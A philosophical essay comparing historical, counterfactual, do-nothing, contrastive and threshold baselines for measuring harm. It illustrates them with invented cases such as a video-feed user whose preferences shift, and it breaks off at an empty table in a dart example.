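# Baselines for measuring harm when a person's preferences and wellbeing change over time

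## What a measurement of harm compares

Saying that something harmed a person usually means that it left the person worse off than in some reference state, which philosophers call the baseline. Courts make this comparison when they award damages. *Loss Counterfactuals* describes how courts in private law consider whether the claimant is in a worse position than she would have been without the wrong. Medical researchers make the same kind of comparison between patients who took a drug and patients who did not. Choosing a baseline is easy when a stone breaks someone's nose, but much harder when the person's wellbeing (how well her life goes for her) would have changed anyway, and harder still when the thing being assessed also changes what she wants and how she judges her own life.

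In an invented example with both complications, Mira uses a video feed for a year. In the second month, a close friend moves away. By the end of the year, she is somewhat less satisfied with her life than at the start, and the feed has changed what she wants from life. Whether the feed harmed her depends on several details that people leave out in everyday talk about harm.

### The parts of a harm claim

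A harm claim needs a person and an event. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, calls them the "recipient" and the "main event", and points out that a single event can harm one person and help another. For example, a candidate who lands a devastating point in a debate harms her opponent and helps herself. The claim also needs to be specific about the event, because "the feed" could mean Mira's decision to install the app, her whole year of use, or the company's choice of how to rank videos. Each has its own alternative, so a finding about the ranking does not carry over to installing or using the app.

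The claim also needs a measure of how Mira's life is going and a date or period it applies to. A feed could leave Mira worse off in the month her friend leaves but better off over the year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry separates wellbeing at a particular time from wellbeing over a whole life. Some philosophers think the order of events matters too, so that a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same total wellbeing.

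The measurement also needs a baseline. This might be Mira's own state before the year began (a historical baseline), the state she would have been in without the feed (a counterfactual baseline), the state she would have been in if the company had given her what it owed her (a normative baseline), or a fixed minimum that isn't specific to Mira (a threshold baseline). Finally, if the measure depends on what Mira wants, someone has to choose between the wants she had before the feed and those she has after it. The wants chosen are the evaluating preferences.

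### What a person loses, and compared with what

In *What is Harming?*, Gardner divides a theory of harm into two components, using terms from the legal philosopher Victor Tadros. The currency of harm is what a person loses when something harms her. The measure of harm is the relation between the loss and the event, meaning whether she is worse off than she was, than she would have been, or than she should have been. Gardner objects that writers who conflate the two let assumptions about one settle the other. For example, "the feed did no harm, because she enjoys her evenings" is a claim about currency, while "because she would have been lonely anyway" makes it a claim about measure. Evidence against one of these claims does not refute the other.

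Legal philosophers have often measured harm in terms of a person's interests, but with restrictions. Joel Feinberg counted only setbacks to interests that are also wrongs, and John Kleinig counted only setbacks to the interests a person needs in order to pursue anything else. Gardner instead argues that anything that impedes a person's wellbeing is a harm, and that nothing else is.

One objection is that this counts trivial losses as harms. Seana Shiffrin denies that a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars suffers harm. Gardner replies that harms vary in size, and that the moral reason against causing a very small one can be weak. Rabenberg's *Harm* (2015) likewise counts the billionaire's loss as a harm, though not a severe one. This usage seems better because it separates the question of whether there was any harm from whether there was enough of it to matter.

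Gardner's view also excludes some things that people call harms. If you scratch her car door and nobody ever notices, you may have wronged her, but on her view you have not harmed her. By the same reasoning, a company could wrong Mira without changing her wellbeing, for example by collecting her data without consent.

Gardner prefers a causal measure, on which an event harms a person if it causes a state that is a harm for that person. But her definition of a harm is still comparative. A state is a harm for a person only if she would have had more of some good or less of some bad had she existed without it. If the feed made Mira lonely, the relevant comparison is with a life in which she is not lonely, whether or not she has the feed.

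Not everyone thinks that harm has to involve being worse off than in some other state. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, allows being badly off to count as well. Her basic formula takes a person's level of welfare W, a fixed threshold T and a comparative baseline C, and the person suffers harm if

W < T or W < C.

A professor who loses a few IQ points to a drug is worse off than before, but she is not in a bad state, since she is still very clever. A patient born with a painful condition is in a bad state but has never been better off.

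### Overall harm, partial harm and being in a harmed state

Suppose your left hand is paralysed, and a drug cures it but paralyses your right little finger. You are better off overall but worse off in one respect. Rabenberg, who gives this example, concludes that whoever gave you the drug benefited you greatly and also harmed you. Philosophers call the harm to the finger a pro tanto, or partial, harm. Unruh gives the example of a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. On the usual definition, an event is harmful overall when its partial harms outweigh its partial benefits.

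Immerman is mainly interested in overall harm. If I push you out of the path of a car and you skin your knee, he says that I did not harm you, all things considered. Rabenberg's wording ("worse off in some respect") would count the skinned knee as a harm. The two views are compatible because they answer different questions, but readers can easily mistake a study of one question for a study of the other. A researcher who found that Mira slept less because of the feed would have found a partial harm. A single rating of her whole life would instead combine losses and gains, which can cancel out.

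The word "harm" is also ambiguous. Suppose Ann throws a stone at Bob and breaks his nose. Unruh distinguishes whether Bob is in a harmed state from whether Ann has harmed him, and she thinks that answering the second question requires an answer to the first. The first can be answered without the second, because Bob's nose would be just as broken if he had walked into a door. Similarly, Mira could be in a harmed state at the end of the year because her friend left, even if the feed contributed nothing or helped her.

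Philosophers use "harm" differently enough to cause confusion. Unruh and Gardner use the noun for a state of affairs, such as a broken nose or the pain that goes with it. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, use it for an event that harms you, just as a "surprise" is an event that surprises you. Rabenberg holds that even "being harmed" refers to something that happens to a person. "Bob was harmed on his way to the store" describes an incident, whereas "Bob was sad on his way to the store" describes his state. Below, "harming" is what the event does and "harmed state" is the person's condition.

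### Theories of wellbeing, and which of them follow a person's preferences

Measuring harm in terms of wellbeing requires an account of what wellbeing is. In 1984, Derek Parfit sorted such accounts into three families. His classification is now standard, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against it and proposes a more expansive one.

Hedonism holds that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you whatever experiences you liked for the rest of your life. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. For a hedonist, a change in what Mira wants matters only if it changes how her life feels, which it often will.

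Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Economists took to them because choices can reveal preferences, while pleasures are hard to measure. On these theories, a person's wellbeing can change as soon as her preferences do, even if nothing else in her life has changed. Parfit illustrates the problem with a drug that gives no pleasure but produces a very strong desire for itself every morning. The supply is free and reliable, and going without causes severe suffering. If wellbeing is simply the sum of satisfied desires, taking up the drug seems to improve a person's life greatly, because it gives her a strong desire that she can satisfy every day.

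Desire theorists have tried to repair this. Some give priority to preferences about the shape of a whole life, such as the preference not to become an addict. Others count only the preferences a person would have if she were fully informed. Preferences of both kinds can still change. Bykvist (2022) points out in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time* that what a person would want with full information still depends on her psychological make-up, which can change. One could define ideal preferences so that they never change, for instance as caring about each valuable thing exactly as much as it is valuable. But then the theory would rest entirely on the list of valuable things, and preferences would add nothing to it.

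Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. If friendship is on the list, losing a close friend makes Mira worse off in one respect, even if she has stopped minding by December. Critics find this elitist. Some defenders answer with a hybrid view, on which the listed goods benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them.

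Bykvist calls a theory "attitude-sensitive" if it holds that wellbeing depends at least partly on the match between a person's attitudes and her life. Desire theories are entirely attitude-sensitive, hybrid theories are partly so, and pure objective list theories are not. Hedonism falls somewhere in between, depending on what pleasure is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that if a pleasure is just an experience that the person wants to continue, hedonism becomes hard to distinguish from desire theories.

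Philosophers often want an account of harm to be neutral between theories of wellbeing. De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues in *Harm* that the counterfactual account only appears neutral, and that its best-known difficulties come from implicit judgements about wellbeing that it makes no room for. Even without accepting her whole diagnosis, we can see that currency and measure are not fully independent in Mira's case. Scoring her year on a desire theory requires a choice between her earlier and later preferences, while scoring it on a pure objective list does not.

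Survey research adds a further gap, between wellbeing and the number used to represent it. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) asked people who had answered common questions about happiness and life satisfaction which parts of life they had considered, over what period, and whether they had thought only of themselves. Their answers differed from what researchers assume and varied from one survey question to another. A rating of 7 out of 10 is therefore evidence about wellbeing, and how good that evidence is depends on both the question and the theory of wellbeing.

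### When the event changes the preferences that score it

Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone considering marriage who knows that she will prefer to be single if she marries and prefer to be married if she stays single. Mira's case is similar, except that the feed moves her preferences towards having it rather than against it. This change is an induced preference shift, meaning one that the technology or event under assessment has caused.

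The score also depends on whether one adds up the attitudes a person holds at a given time or her attitudes to a given thing over her life. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, imagines a woman who owns a watch and a ring all her life. When young, she values the watch at 10 and the ring at −5; when old, she values them at −3 and 7. Adding up her young attitudes gives 5, which is how well off she is when young. Adding up her young and old attitudes to the watch gives 7, which is how good the watch is for her over her life. Moreno argues that both measures are legitimate, and that people confuse them when they are scoring a period of life, because a person can have attitudes to a period and also holds attitudes during it. "Was that year good for Mira?" may therefore have a different answer from "How well off was Mira during that year?"

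"Worsening" is also ambiguous. Rabenberg uses "historical worsening" for a decline in some component of a person's wellbeing. But a person can also worsen morally, by becoming crueller or less honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that giving to charity may be morally good, but that whether it is good for the giver is an open question. Johansson and Risberg similarly treat a person's moral worth as separate from her wellbeing, and as something her wrongdoing can lower. Socrates, Plato and Aristotle each made virtue part of the good life, so on their views a person who becomes morally worse also becomes worse off. On most modern theories that link has to be argued for, and Mira could end the year happier but less kind.

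### Mira's case in numbers

Mira and the figures below are invented. The satisfaction column shows her answers on a scale from 0 to 10, taken at face value, and the answers she would have given in the alternatives. Her friend moves away in all three versions of the year. The preference columns give scores for life with the feed and life without it, first by what Mira wanted before the year and then by what she wants after a year of using the feed.

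| State | Reported satisfaction | Score by earlier preferences | Score by later preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the year (historical baseline) | 7 | – | – |
| After the year, with the feed (what happened) | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| After the year, without the feed (counterfactual baseline) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| After the year, with a feed that gives users what its designers owe them (normative baseline) | 6.5 | – | – |
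| Minimum acceptable level (threshold baseline) | 5.5 | – | – |

The preference scores use a separate scale, so the 5 in the earlier-preferences column can't be compared with the 5 for satisfaction. Whether the feed counts as having harmed Mira depends on the baseline, and also on which of her two sets of preferences is used. A real researcher would also have much less information than the table gives. The researcher could ask Mira for the 7 and the 6, but would have to estimate the 5 and the 6.5, since they describe years that nobody lived, and defend the 5.5 as a judgement about how much is enough.

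## Comparing people with how they were before

The simplest measure of harm uses only Mira's 7 and 6, which a researcher could get by asking her. On what Immerman calls the simple temporal account, an act harms you if and only if it leaves you worse off than you were before.

Immerman thinks the account's biggest advantage is that it doesn't use counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had gone differently. Counterfactual theories have had problems in other parts of philosophy, and a theory of harm without counterfactuals might avoid them.

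The account also fits the ordinary idea of loss. In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, Perry (2003) argues that a person suffers harm only if something causes one of her interests to fall below its earlier level. He calls this historical worsening, and he doesn't think it is sufficient for harm. This requirement explains why failing to help someone is different from harming her. If a stranger decides not to give you a thousand pounds, you are poorer than you might have been, but you haven't lost anything.

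How much the account covers depends on what we include in the earlier state. Feinberg imagined a kidnapper who makes a model miss a beauty pageant that she would have won, along with a million dollars. He thought that she was no worse off than before, and concluded that a person can be harmed without becoming worse off. Perry replies that she lost the option of entering, which she had before the kidnapping. This seems right, but it complicates the account. An option's value depends partly on what would happen if the person took it, so a baseline that includes options is no longer just a record of how the person was doing.

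### An illness that would have got worse anyway

Immerman's counterexample is a case he calls Slow Decline. You have a disease that makes you feel worse and worse, and your doctor gives you a treatment that slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that your wellbeing is 60 when the treatment starts and 50 when it ends, and would have been 30 without it. On the simple account, we compare 50 with 60 and get the clearly wrong answer that the treatment harmed you by 10.

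The mistake comes from comparing two states that differ in more than one way. The disease and the treatment both affected you between the two dates, and subtracting one state from the other can't separate their effects. Immerman concludes that a good baseline should hold external factors constant, as medical researchers do by using a comparison group. Whether a factor is external depends on the event being assessed. If the treatment gives you a second illness, that illness is one of the treatment's effects, and the right comparison is with a state in which you have neither the treatment nor the second illness. Immerman thinks this also makes moral sense, since it would be unfair to blame the doctor for the disease.

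The opposite error occurs when someone was about to get better. In Unruh's example, a doctor gives such a patient a drug that delays her recovery. She is no worse off than she was the day before, so on the simple account she has not been harmed. Unruh replies that she is still worse off than she was before she fell ill, and that a longer illness is a more severe harm. But this reply works only because the patient was once healthy.

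Children often have no such period, because they are supposed to improve. A girl who reads at a typical level for her age at six might, after three years of very bad schooling, read like a typical seven-year-old at nine. Any comparison with her earlier self would still show a gain. Conversely, if most children became less satisfied with their lives between eleven and fifteen whatever they did, anything they took up at eleven would look harmful. Applying one measure at different ages is also hard, because the constant supervision that is good for a toddler is bad for a teenager.

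Perry discusses a related case in which someone does something to a woman's body before she conceives, and as a result the fetus develops only one arm. The child never lost an arm, yet this looks like harm. Perry tentatively suggests that a fetus has a natural potential to develop two arms, just as a sick body has a natural potential to heal, and that interfering with such a potential is itself a worsening. He admits this is "slippery ground", because we could describe almost any missed improvement as interference with some potential. He therefore counts only potentials that are part of the affected being's nature.

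That restriction would probably cover a drug that stunts a child's growth. Whether it covers the girl's reading is much less clear, since few children learn to read unless someone teaches them. If it doesn't, Perry's view would be that her school merely failed to benefit her. Many people would want to say that the school harmed her, but a comparison with how she was at six doesn't support that claim.

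### Requiring the event to cause the drop

The obvious way to handle Slow Decline is to add a causal requirement. On what Immerman calls the causal temporal account, an act harms you if and only if it causes you to be worse off than you were before. The treatment then doesn't count as harmful, because the disease caused the decline.

Zhou defends this causal-historical account in *What it means for an event to harm* (2024). Zhou had already argued for the matching view of the harmed state in *What it means to suffer harm*, while describing it as the most unpopular view available. In the 2024 paper, Zhou relies on common-sense judgements about what caused what and takes no position on what causation is, except to assume that simple counterfactual theories are false. On those theories, one event causes another if and only if the second would not have happened without the first.

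Perry's variation on an old American court case shows why the account needs that assumption. A fire burns down a house. If it hadn't, a second fire would have reached the house at exactly the same moment and destroyed it. The first fire obviously caused the owner's loss, and Perry thinks it equally obvious that whoever set it harmed the owner. But a simple counterfactual theory implies that the first fire didn't cause the loss, because the owner would have lost the house anyway. Perry allows that counterfactuals may help us work out what caused what, and that courts should often use them to set compensation, but he thinks that whether the result was a harm depends only on a comparison of before and after.

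This repair solves only part of the problem. A purely historical account still doesn't count the bad school as harming the girl, because her wellbeing didn't drop. The treatment in Slow Decline no longer counts as a harm, but it doesn't count as a benefit either if benefiting someone means causing her to be better off than before, even though the treatment left you 20 points higher than you would otherwise have been.

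Immerman objects to the causal version with a case he calls Near Accident. I push you out of a distracted driver's way, and you skin your knee. You were happy and carefree a moment ago, and now you are bleeding because of my push. The causal version therefore counts the push as a harm, even though it saved your life. Immerman concludes that we can't decide which outside factors to hold constant by looking at causation alone, and that we also have to consider what the driver would have done.

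Zhou's account concerns partial harm, so it implies only that the push in Near Accident harmed you in one respect, which Immerman can accept. Perry takes a similar view of a rescuer who has to break a man's arm to save his life. Feinberg held that the rescuer does no harm, because the rescue outweighs the injury. Perry answers that the broken arm is a harm, which saving the man's life may justify. He doesn't think we can add up someone's health, dignity, privacy and property into a single interest that goes up or down.

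This accounts for the skinned knee, but it is harder to get the right overall verdict on pushing you out of the road. Zhou says that one can easily build an account of overall harm from an account of partial harm. Suppose we do so by measuring both gains and losses against how you were before. You were alive before the push and alive after it, so your survival isn't a gain. The only change is the skinned knee, so the push comes out as harmful overall. To credit the push with saving your life, we have to compare what happened with the crash that would have happened without it. Perry can avoid this problem by refusing to calculate a total, but someone who wants to know whether a product left its users better or worse off overall needs one.

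### Worse off, or badly off

Unruh defends the historical comparison differently, because she thinks its critics confuse the state of being harmed with the act of harming. In her version of Slow Decline, a doctor gives a terminally ill patient a drug that slightly slows the deterioration. Unruh thinks the patient suffers harm, since she is worse off than before. It would be absurd to say that the doctor harmed her, but comparing her condition at two times doesn't imply anything about who or what was responsible for the decline.

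She also argues that the harmed state can't depend on what would otherwise have happened. A broken nose is in the same condition whether or not anyone could have prevented the break.

The historical comparison still misses the harm suffered by the patient born in pain, so Unruh's hybrid account also counts being badly off as harm. In its final form, the account compares a person's wellbeing with her own earlier wellbeing and with a neutral threshold, below which her life is going badly and not just less well than it might. Some philosophers use only the threshold. The threshold also helps with some cases where someone blocks an improvement. If Ann stops an ambulance on its way to Bob, who is in pain, Bob suffers harm because he is badly off, and Ann has plausibly harmed him by prolonging that harm. If she stops a van bringing his Christmas present, he only misses a benefit. The girl with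 the bad school falls between these cases. On the hybrid account, she suffers harm only if reading poorly is bad for her, and not just less good than reading well.

Rabenberg challenges the added condition with a case in which your right arm has been torn off and someone uses a magic wand to give you a new one. The new arm hurts when you raise it and often falls asleep. It is in a bad state, but Rabenberg finds it very odd to say that you are harmed after getting it. He thinks we have to ask how you came to be in that state. Unruh discusses a similar case, in which a fairy's potion reduces Cinderella's toothache without ending it. She accepts that Cinderella is in a harmed state, because her tooth still hurts, and also in a benefited state, because it hurts less than it did. Unruh sees no contradiction, since the two descriptions use different baselines.

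本間 objects in *害のハイブリッド説の批判的検討* that the hybrid account doesn't give a unified explanation of harm and leaves some cases indeterminate. Unruh answers the first objection by arguing that both of the account's conditions describe an adverse effect on the person's actual welfare, whereas a missed benefit only changes how her life compares with an imagined one. She concedes something close to the second, because she thinks there may be no straightforward answer to whether Cinderella is in a harmed state overall.

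She has a good reason to leave the question open. Suppose Ann's welfare has fallen from 15 to 5, while Bob's has always been −5. Subtracting Ann's loss of 10 from her present level of 5 gives −5, which makes her appear as badly off as Bob, even though her life is going well and his is going badly. Anyone who measures harm on the hybrid account therefore has to report a person's present level of welfare and the change in it separately.

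Unruh suggests that the severity of a loss depends on both its size and how long it lasts. Someone whose wellbeing drops from 100 to 50 and stays there for ten years would suffer a harm of 50 × 10 = 500. She describes this formula as overly simple, but it shows that a before-and-after difference leaves out the duration of the loss.

### Which earlier date?

"Before" can refer to any earlier time, and the choice can reverse the verdict. Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg used this against the hybrid account, with an example that Unruh (2024), in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, simplifies. Cesar's wellbeing is 0 and will stay there unless he takes a pill. The pill would raise it to 10 for a while, after which it would settle at 1. So his wellbeing at three successive times is

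0, 10, 1.

Cesar ends up 9 points worse off than he was at the middle date, but 1 point better off than at the first. The critics find it implausible that he suffers any harm, since they see no reason against taking the pill. They add that if severity depends on duration, the long loss after the peak would outweigh the short gain before it.

Unruh compares this with two other cases that have the same three numbers.

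| Case | What would happen without the pill | Change from first date to last | Change from middle date to last | Does the pill cause the drop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial Pill | Wellbeing stays at 0 | +1 | −9 | No, its effect wears off |
| Harmful Pill | Wellbeing rises to 10 and stays there | +1 | −9 | Yes |
| No Pill | (There is no pill) | +1 | −9 | – |

Unruh argues that Cesar suffers a harm in all three cases, because a fall from 10 to 1 is bad for him whatever causes it. But taking the pill harms him only in Harmful Pill. A painkiller that wears off doesn't cause the returning headache, and the beneficial pill doesn't cause the drop that follows its peak. Unruh thinks that the right baseline is usually the time just before the person enters the harmful state, but that it varies with context. When Cesar is deciding whether to take the beneficial pill, he should compare the end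 with the beginning, because the pill is responsible for that difference.

This way of choosing seems reasonable, but it relies on already knowing what the pill does. A researcher who had only the three numbers couldn't tell Beneficial Pill from Harmful Pill. The table distinguishes them by what would have happened without the pill, which is the kind of information the historical account was supposed to make unnecessary. A rule that always sets the date just before the event works for Beneficial Pill but can fail for Harmful Pill. If Cesar swallows the harmful pill at the first date and it takes effect only after the peak, the rule gives +1 for a pill that left him 9 points worse off.

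The same critics point out that a dead person has no level of wellbeing, so death is neither a drop in wellbeing nor a low level of it. Among other replies, Unruh suggests that a flourishing life that is about to end is already worse than one that will continue. Like Perry's answer about the pageant, this makes a person's prospects part of how she is doing now.

### Mira's loss of one point

Mira went from 7 to 6, so on a historical baseline she lost 1 point. If her answers track her wellbeing, and 6 is still a good life, she is in a harmed state on Unruh's account because of the drop alone. Getting even this far requires her to have used the scale in the same way both times. (Researchers sometimes check by asking people to rate their earlier state again afterwards.)

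The starting date matters here too. Suppose Mira had also given a score of 4 in the third month, just after her friend moved away. Measured from that month, she gained 2 points. If she had waited until then to install the app, perhaps because she was lonely, the 4 would have been her "before" score and the feed would have appeared to help her. Studies that follow people from the day they take up a product will make the product look better than it is whenever people tend to take it up at a low point, since some of them would have recovered anyway.

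To say that the feed harmed her on the causal-historical account, we also have to show that it caused the drop. Common sense is usually enough to identify what skinned your knee, but a feed acts gradually, over months in which many other things happen to her. Her friend's departure is an obvious alternative explanation. In the invented figures, she would have ended the year at 5 without the feed. As with the treatment in Slow Decline, she got worse while using it but would have got even worse without it. The feed could still have caused her a partial harm, such as lost sleep. But the fall from 7 to 6 alone is equally consistent with the feed lowering her score by a point, making no difference, or preventing a larger fall. To tell which happened, we have to estimate how her year would have gone without the feed.

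## Comparing people with how they would otherwise have been

To find out what the feed did to Mira, we can compare her year with the year she would have had without it. Philosophers call this the counterfactual account of harm. Hanna (2015), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, states it in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. An event is harmful overall for a person if and only if she is better off in the nearest possible world where it doesn't happen, meaning the one most like the actual world. As a quantity, this becomes

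harm = wellbeing in the nearest world without the event − actual wellbeing,

so a negative result is a benefit.

In Slow Decline, the treatment leaves you at 50 instead of 30, so the harm is 30 − 50 = −20, a benefit of 20 points. The disease is present with or without the treatment, so its effects aren't counted as harm done by the treatment. On this account, the push in Near Accident also benefits you, because it saves your life, and the bad school harmed the girl if she would otherwise have gone to a better one.

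Immerman describes this as the most popular account of harm. He lists Justin Klocksiem, who defends it, among the philosophers who value it for being intuitive, explaining a great deal and avoiding objections that its rivals face. Carlson (2018) criticizes the account in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, but grants that it is simple and can explain why death is usually bad for the person who dies.

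Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, argues that the comparison has to remove one particular event. If someone dies in an accident at fifty, we compare this with what would have happened without that accident. She would probably have lived some years more, but almost certainly not forever. So the fact that everyone is worse off than in some possible world, such as one without ageing, doesn't mean that everyone has been harmed.

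### When something worse would have happened

Alastair Norcross gives the best-known counterexample. Bobby Knight, a basketball coach known for his temper, gets angry with a philosopher called Phil and chokes him. Knight has been taking anger-management classes, and without them he would have dismembered Phil instead. Suppose Phil's wellbeing is 10 if Knight leaves him alone, 4 if Knight chokes him and 0 if Knight dismembers him. In the nearest world where Knight doesn't choke Phil, he dismembers him, so Phil's wellbeing is 0. The harm of the choking is then 0 − 4 = −4, so it counts as a benefit.

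Philosophers call this the preemption problem, because the actual injury takes the place of a worse one. Eggleston (2025) points out in *Some Acts Really Harm* that the problem is general. The more malevolent someone is, the more likely his cruel acts are to count as benefits, since he would otherwise have done something crueller. The counterfactual account can also count kind acts as harms. In a case from Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, you cheer up a sad friend with a few kind words, but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal, which would have cheered her up more.

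In some preemption cases, the account's verdict is easier to accept. Ben Bradley imagines Batman dying of a heart attack moments before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Klocksiem and Hanna say that the heart attack is a partial harm, but not a harm overall unless it hurts more than the cannonball would have. This seems right, because Batman has a reason to prefer the less painful death but otherwise has little reason to care which one kills him. Phil, however, has a very good reason to care about being choked, because Knight could have left him alone.

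Hanna therefore proposes comparing a free action with the nearest world where the agent doesn't freely do anything of the same type, with types set by the agent's most basic intention. Choking and dismembering are both ways of hurting Phil, so we compare the choking with a world where Knight doesn't try to hurt him. Immerman replies with a case where Knight has the delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat makes them better people. In this case, if Knight hadn't wanted to hurt Phil, he would have tried to help him with the bat. If the bat would have injured Phil more than the choking did, the choking again counts as a benefit.

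Neil Feit proposes a different account, plural harm, on which several events can together harm someone even if none of them does so alone. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same instant, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shot harms him overall, because he would have died without it, but the two together harm him, because he would have lived if neither had been fired. Plural harm is a sensible description of this case, but it doesn't help with Phil's, because he suffers only one attack. According to Hanna, Feit's account still implies that the choking benefits Phil.

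### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Immerman thinks the problem in Phil's case is that the baseline isn't neutral. It replaces the choking with a dismemberment, and almost anything is better than being dismembered. He proposes a do-nothing baseline, on which you harm someone if and only if you leave her worse off than if you had done nothing to her. If Knight had done nothing, Phil would have been at 10, so the harm is 10 − 4 = 6. Your kind words also count as a benefit, since your friend would have stayed sad if you had done nothing.

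The do-nothing baseline removes the agent's contribution but not the driver's, so the push in Near Accident still counts as a benefit. The same reasoning is less comfortable when the other person is malicious. Immerman imagines members of two rival gangs with orders to kill the same politician. One kills him, knowing that the other would have done it. If the killer had done nothing, the politician would still be dead, so on this baseline the killing didn't harm him.

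Immerman accepts this, and notes that the ordinary counterfactual account gives the same result. He thinks we should assess the agents together for some crimes. In one example, a gangster drugs a witness, and his partner then stabs the unconscious man to death. If the witness hadn't been drugged, he would have been awake for the stabbing, and if he hadn't been stabbed, he would have woken in agony and died hours later. Each act therefore left him better off than if only that act had been omitted, but he would have lived if both men had done nothing. Immerman concludes that the two acts together harmed him, which is close to Feit's view. He leaves open how much of the harm to assign to each man.

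The do-nothing baseline also needs a clear definition of doing nothing. Immerman takes it to cover the same period as the action, which is easy to apply to a choking that lasts a minute or so. For a company that has run a service for ten years, "doing nothing to users" this year could mean leaving the service as it is or switching it off, and these could affect users very differently.

### Failing to give someone a benefit

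Bradley's other case concerns an omission. Batman buys a set of golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to get them. The Joker asks Batman why he doesn't keep them, and Batman decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman hadn't kept the clubs, so on the counterfactual account Batman harmed him. Bradley thinks Batman merely failed to benefit Robin.

On the do-nothing baseline, Batman did not harm Robin by keeping the clubs, because Robin is no worse off than if Batman had done nothing. Other philosophers try to get this result by saying that keeping the clubs isn't an action. But Immerman points out that Batman could have given the clubs to the Joker. That is clearly an action, and it still doesn't seem to harm Robin.

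Klocksiem defends the counterfactual account by examining the nearest world more closely. In his version, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it. Someone who changes his mind that easily probably wasn't going to give Jughead the hat anyway, so Jughead may not have lost anything. Hanna agrees when Archie's reasons are selfish. But suppose Archie kept the hat only because a fashion critic had mocked it and he worried that Jughead wouldn't like it. Then the nearest world may well be one where he ignores the critic and Jughead gets the hat.

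Hanna thinks Batman did harm Robin, though only slightly. The Joker harmed Robin by talking Batman out of the gift, but he affected Robin only by changing Batman's mind. So if the change of mind did no harm, neither did the Joker. Hanna suspects that people resist saying Batman harmed Robin because they are more willing to call an act harmful when they disapprove of it, and they disapprove of the Joker more than of Batman.

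The do-nothing baseline is harder to accept when someone neglects a dog. Neglecting a dog is a way of doing nothing to it, so on Immerman's view the owner fails to benefit the dog but doesn't harm it. Immerman adds that failing to benefit can be very wrong, and that a man who ignores a drowning child acts far worse than a woman who accidentally steps on someone's foot. Many people will still think the owner harmed the dog, perhaps because he owed it food. They can agree with Immerman about how the dog would have fared if fed, but disagree about whether to measure harm against that outcome.

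### Letting the contrast or the conversation decide

Northcott doubts that any single comparison is always the right one. He defines harm as a relation that includes the alternatives. A person suffers harm from an event c, rather than an alternative c*, if and only if

1. c rather than c* causes outcome e rather than outcome e*, and
2. e leaves the person worse off than e* would have done.

So choking Phil harms him compared with leaving him alone, but not compared with dismembering him. On this view, the question "Did the choking harm Phil?" is incomplete until we specify the alternative to choking him, which is usually clear from context. Northcott thinks that once we have fixed the contrasts, whether there was harm is as objective as the counterfactuals.

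Northcott uses the idea of relevant alternatives to explain judgements that a simple counterfactual account can't. Suppose you promise to water my plants while I am away, but forget. The plants would have survived if either you or the Queen of England had watered them. Northcott thinks only you have harmed me, because only your watering them is a relevant alternative. He admits that preemption remains unsettled. People say that a loan shark harms a man by breaking his legs, even if hired thugs would otherwise have broken them. But suppose a hotel guest hands back an unused drinks coupon, and the receptionist gives it to a new guest, whose free drink makes him ill. People don't say that the first guest harmed him, since the receptionist had plenty of other coupons. The two cases have the same structure, so Northcott suspects that the way we describe them affects our judgements.

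Immerman objects that almost any action is harmful compared with some alternative. Giving a poor person a hundred dollars is harmful compared with giving her two hundred, and a gruesome murder is a benefit compared with a more gruesome one. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants "do no harm" to be a complete moral rule. It matters less for measurement, where having to name the alternative gives researchers a claim they can test, such as "The feed harmed this user compared with a chronological feed."

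Norcross thinks that the context of a conversation determines which alternative an act should be compared with. In his example, his father's will leaves him half the estate. Without a will, he would have inherited all of it, but he has been a bad son and deserves none of it. In a conversation about his plans to invest the whole estate, it may be true to say that the will harmed him, but in one about how badly he treated his father, it may be true to say that it benefited him. Norcross concludes that there are no basic facts of the form "this act harmed that person", only facts about whether an act leaves the person better or worse off than other acts would.

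Eggleston objects that Norcross's view makes some very odd statements true. Someone could correctly say, "Yesterday I called the act a harming, and what I said was true, but the act was not a harming." Someone who knew everything about the will and its effects would still need to know how the conversation had gone to tell whether yesterday's remark was true. Competent speakers easily notice that "here" refers to different places depending on the speaker, and Eggleston doubts that they could all have missed something similar about "harm".

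Eggleston gives up the nearest-world reading of the counterfactual account because he thinks the Knight case refutes it. He defends two other readings, which compare the act with what would have happened if the agent had been inactive or absent. Norcross had tried to refute both with a case in which a victim will suffer excruciating agony unless a passer-by presses a button. Button 99 reduces the agony very slightly, each lower number reduces it further, and button 0 prevents it altogether. The passer-by presses 99. Norcross thinks it obvious that she harms the victim, while Eggleston thinks that she benefits him very slightly and behaves monstrously.

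Eggleston supports this by reversing the case. Suppose a man will enjoy extreme pleasure unless someone presses one of several buttons, and a woman presses the one that reduces his pleasure only slightly. It is natural to say that she harmed him a little, even though most of her other options would have left him with far less pleasure. I find this persuasive, provided that we don't use the size of the harm to judge the person who did it. The passer-by could have prevented all of the victim's pain without any sacrifice, and a comparison with inaction leaves that out.

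Carlson raises a different problem, about choosing between options. You can throw a dart at either of two boards. Hitting board 1 wins $1,000. A ring around it wins $1,200 but is too thin for you to aim at. Hitting board 2 wins $100. Suppose that if you hadn't hit board 1, you would have hit the ring, and that if you hadn't hit board 2, you would have missed everything.

| What you hit | What you win | What you would otherwise have won | Result on the counterfactual account |
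|---|---|---|---|
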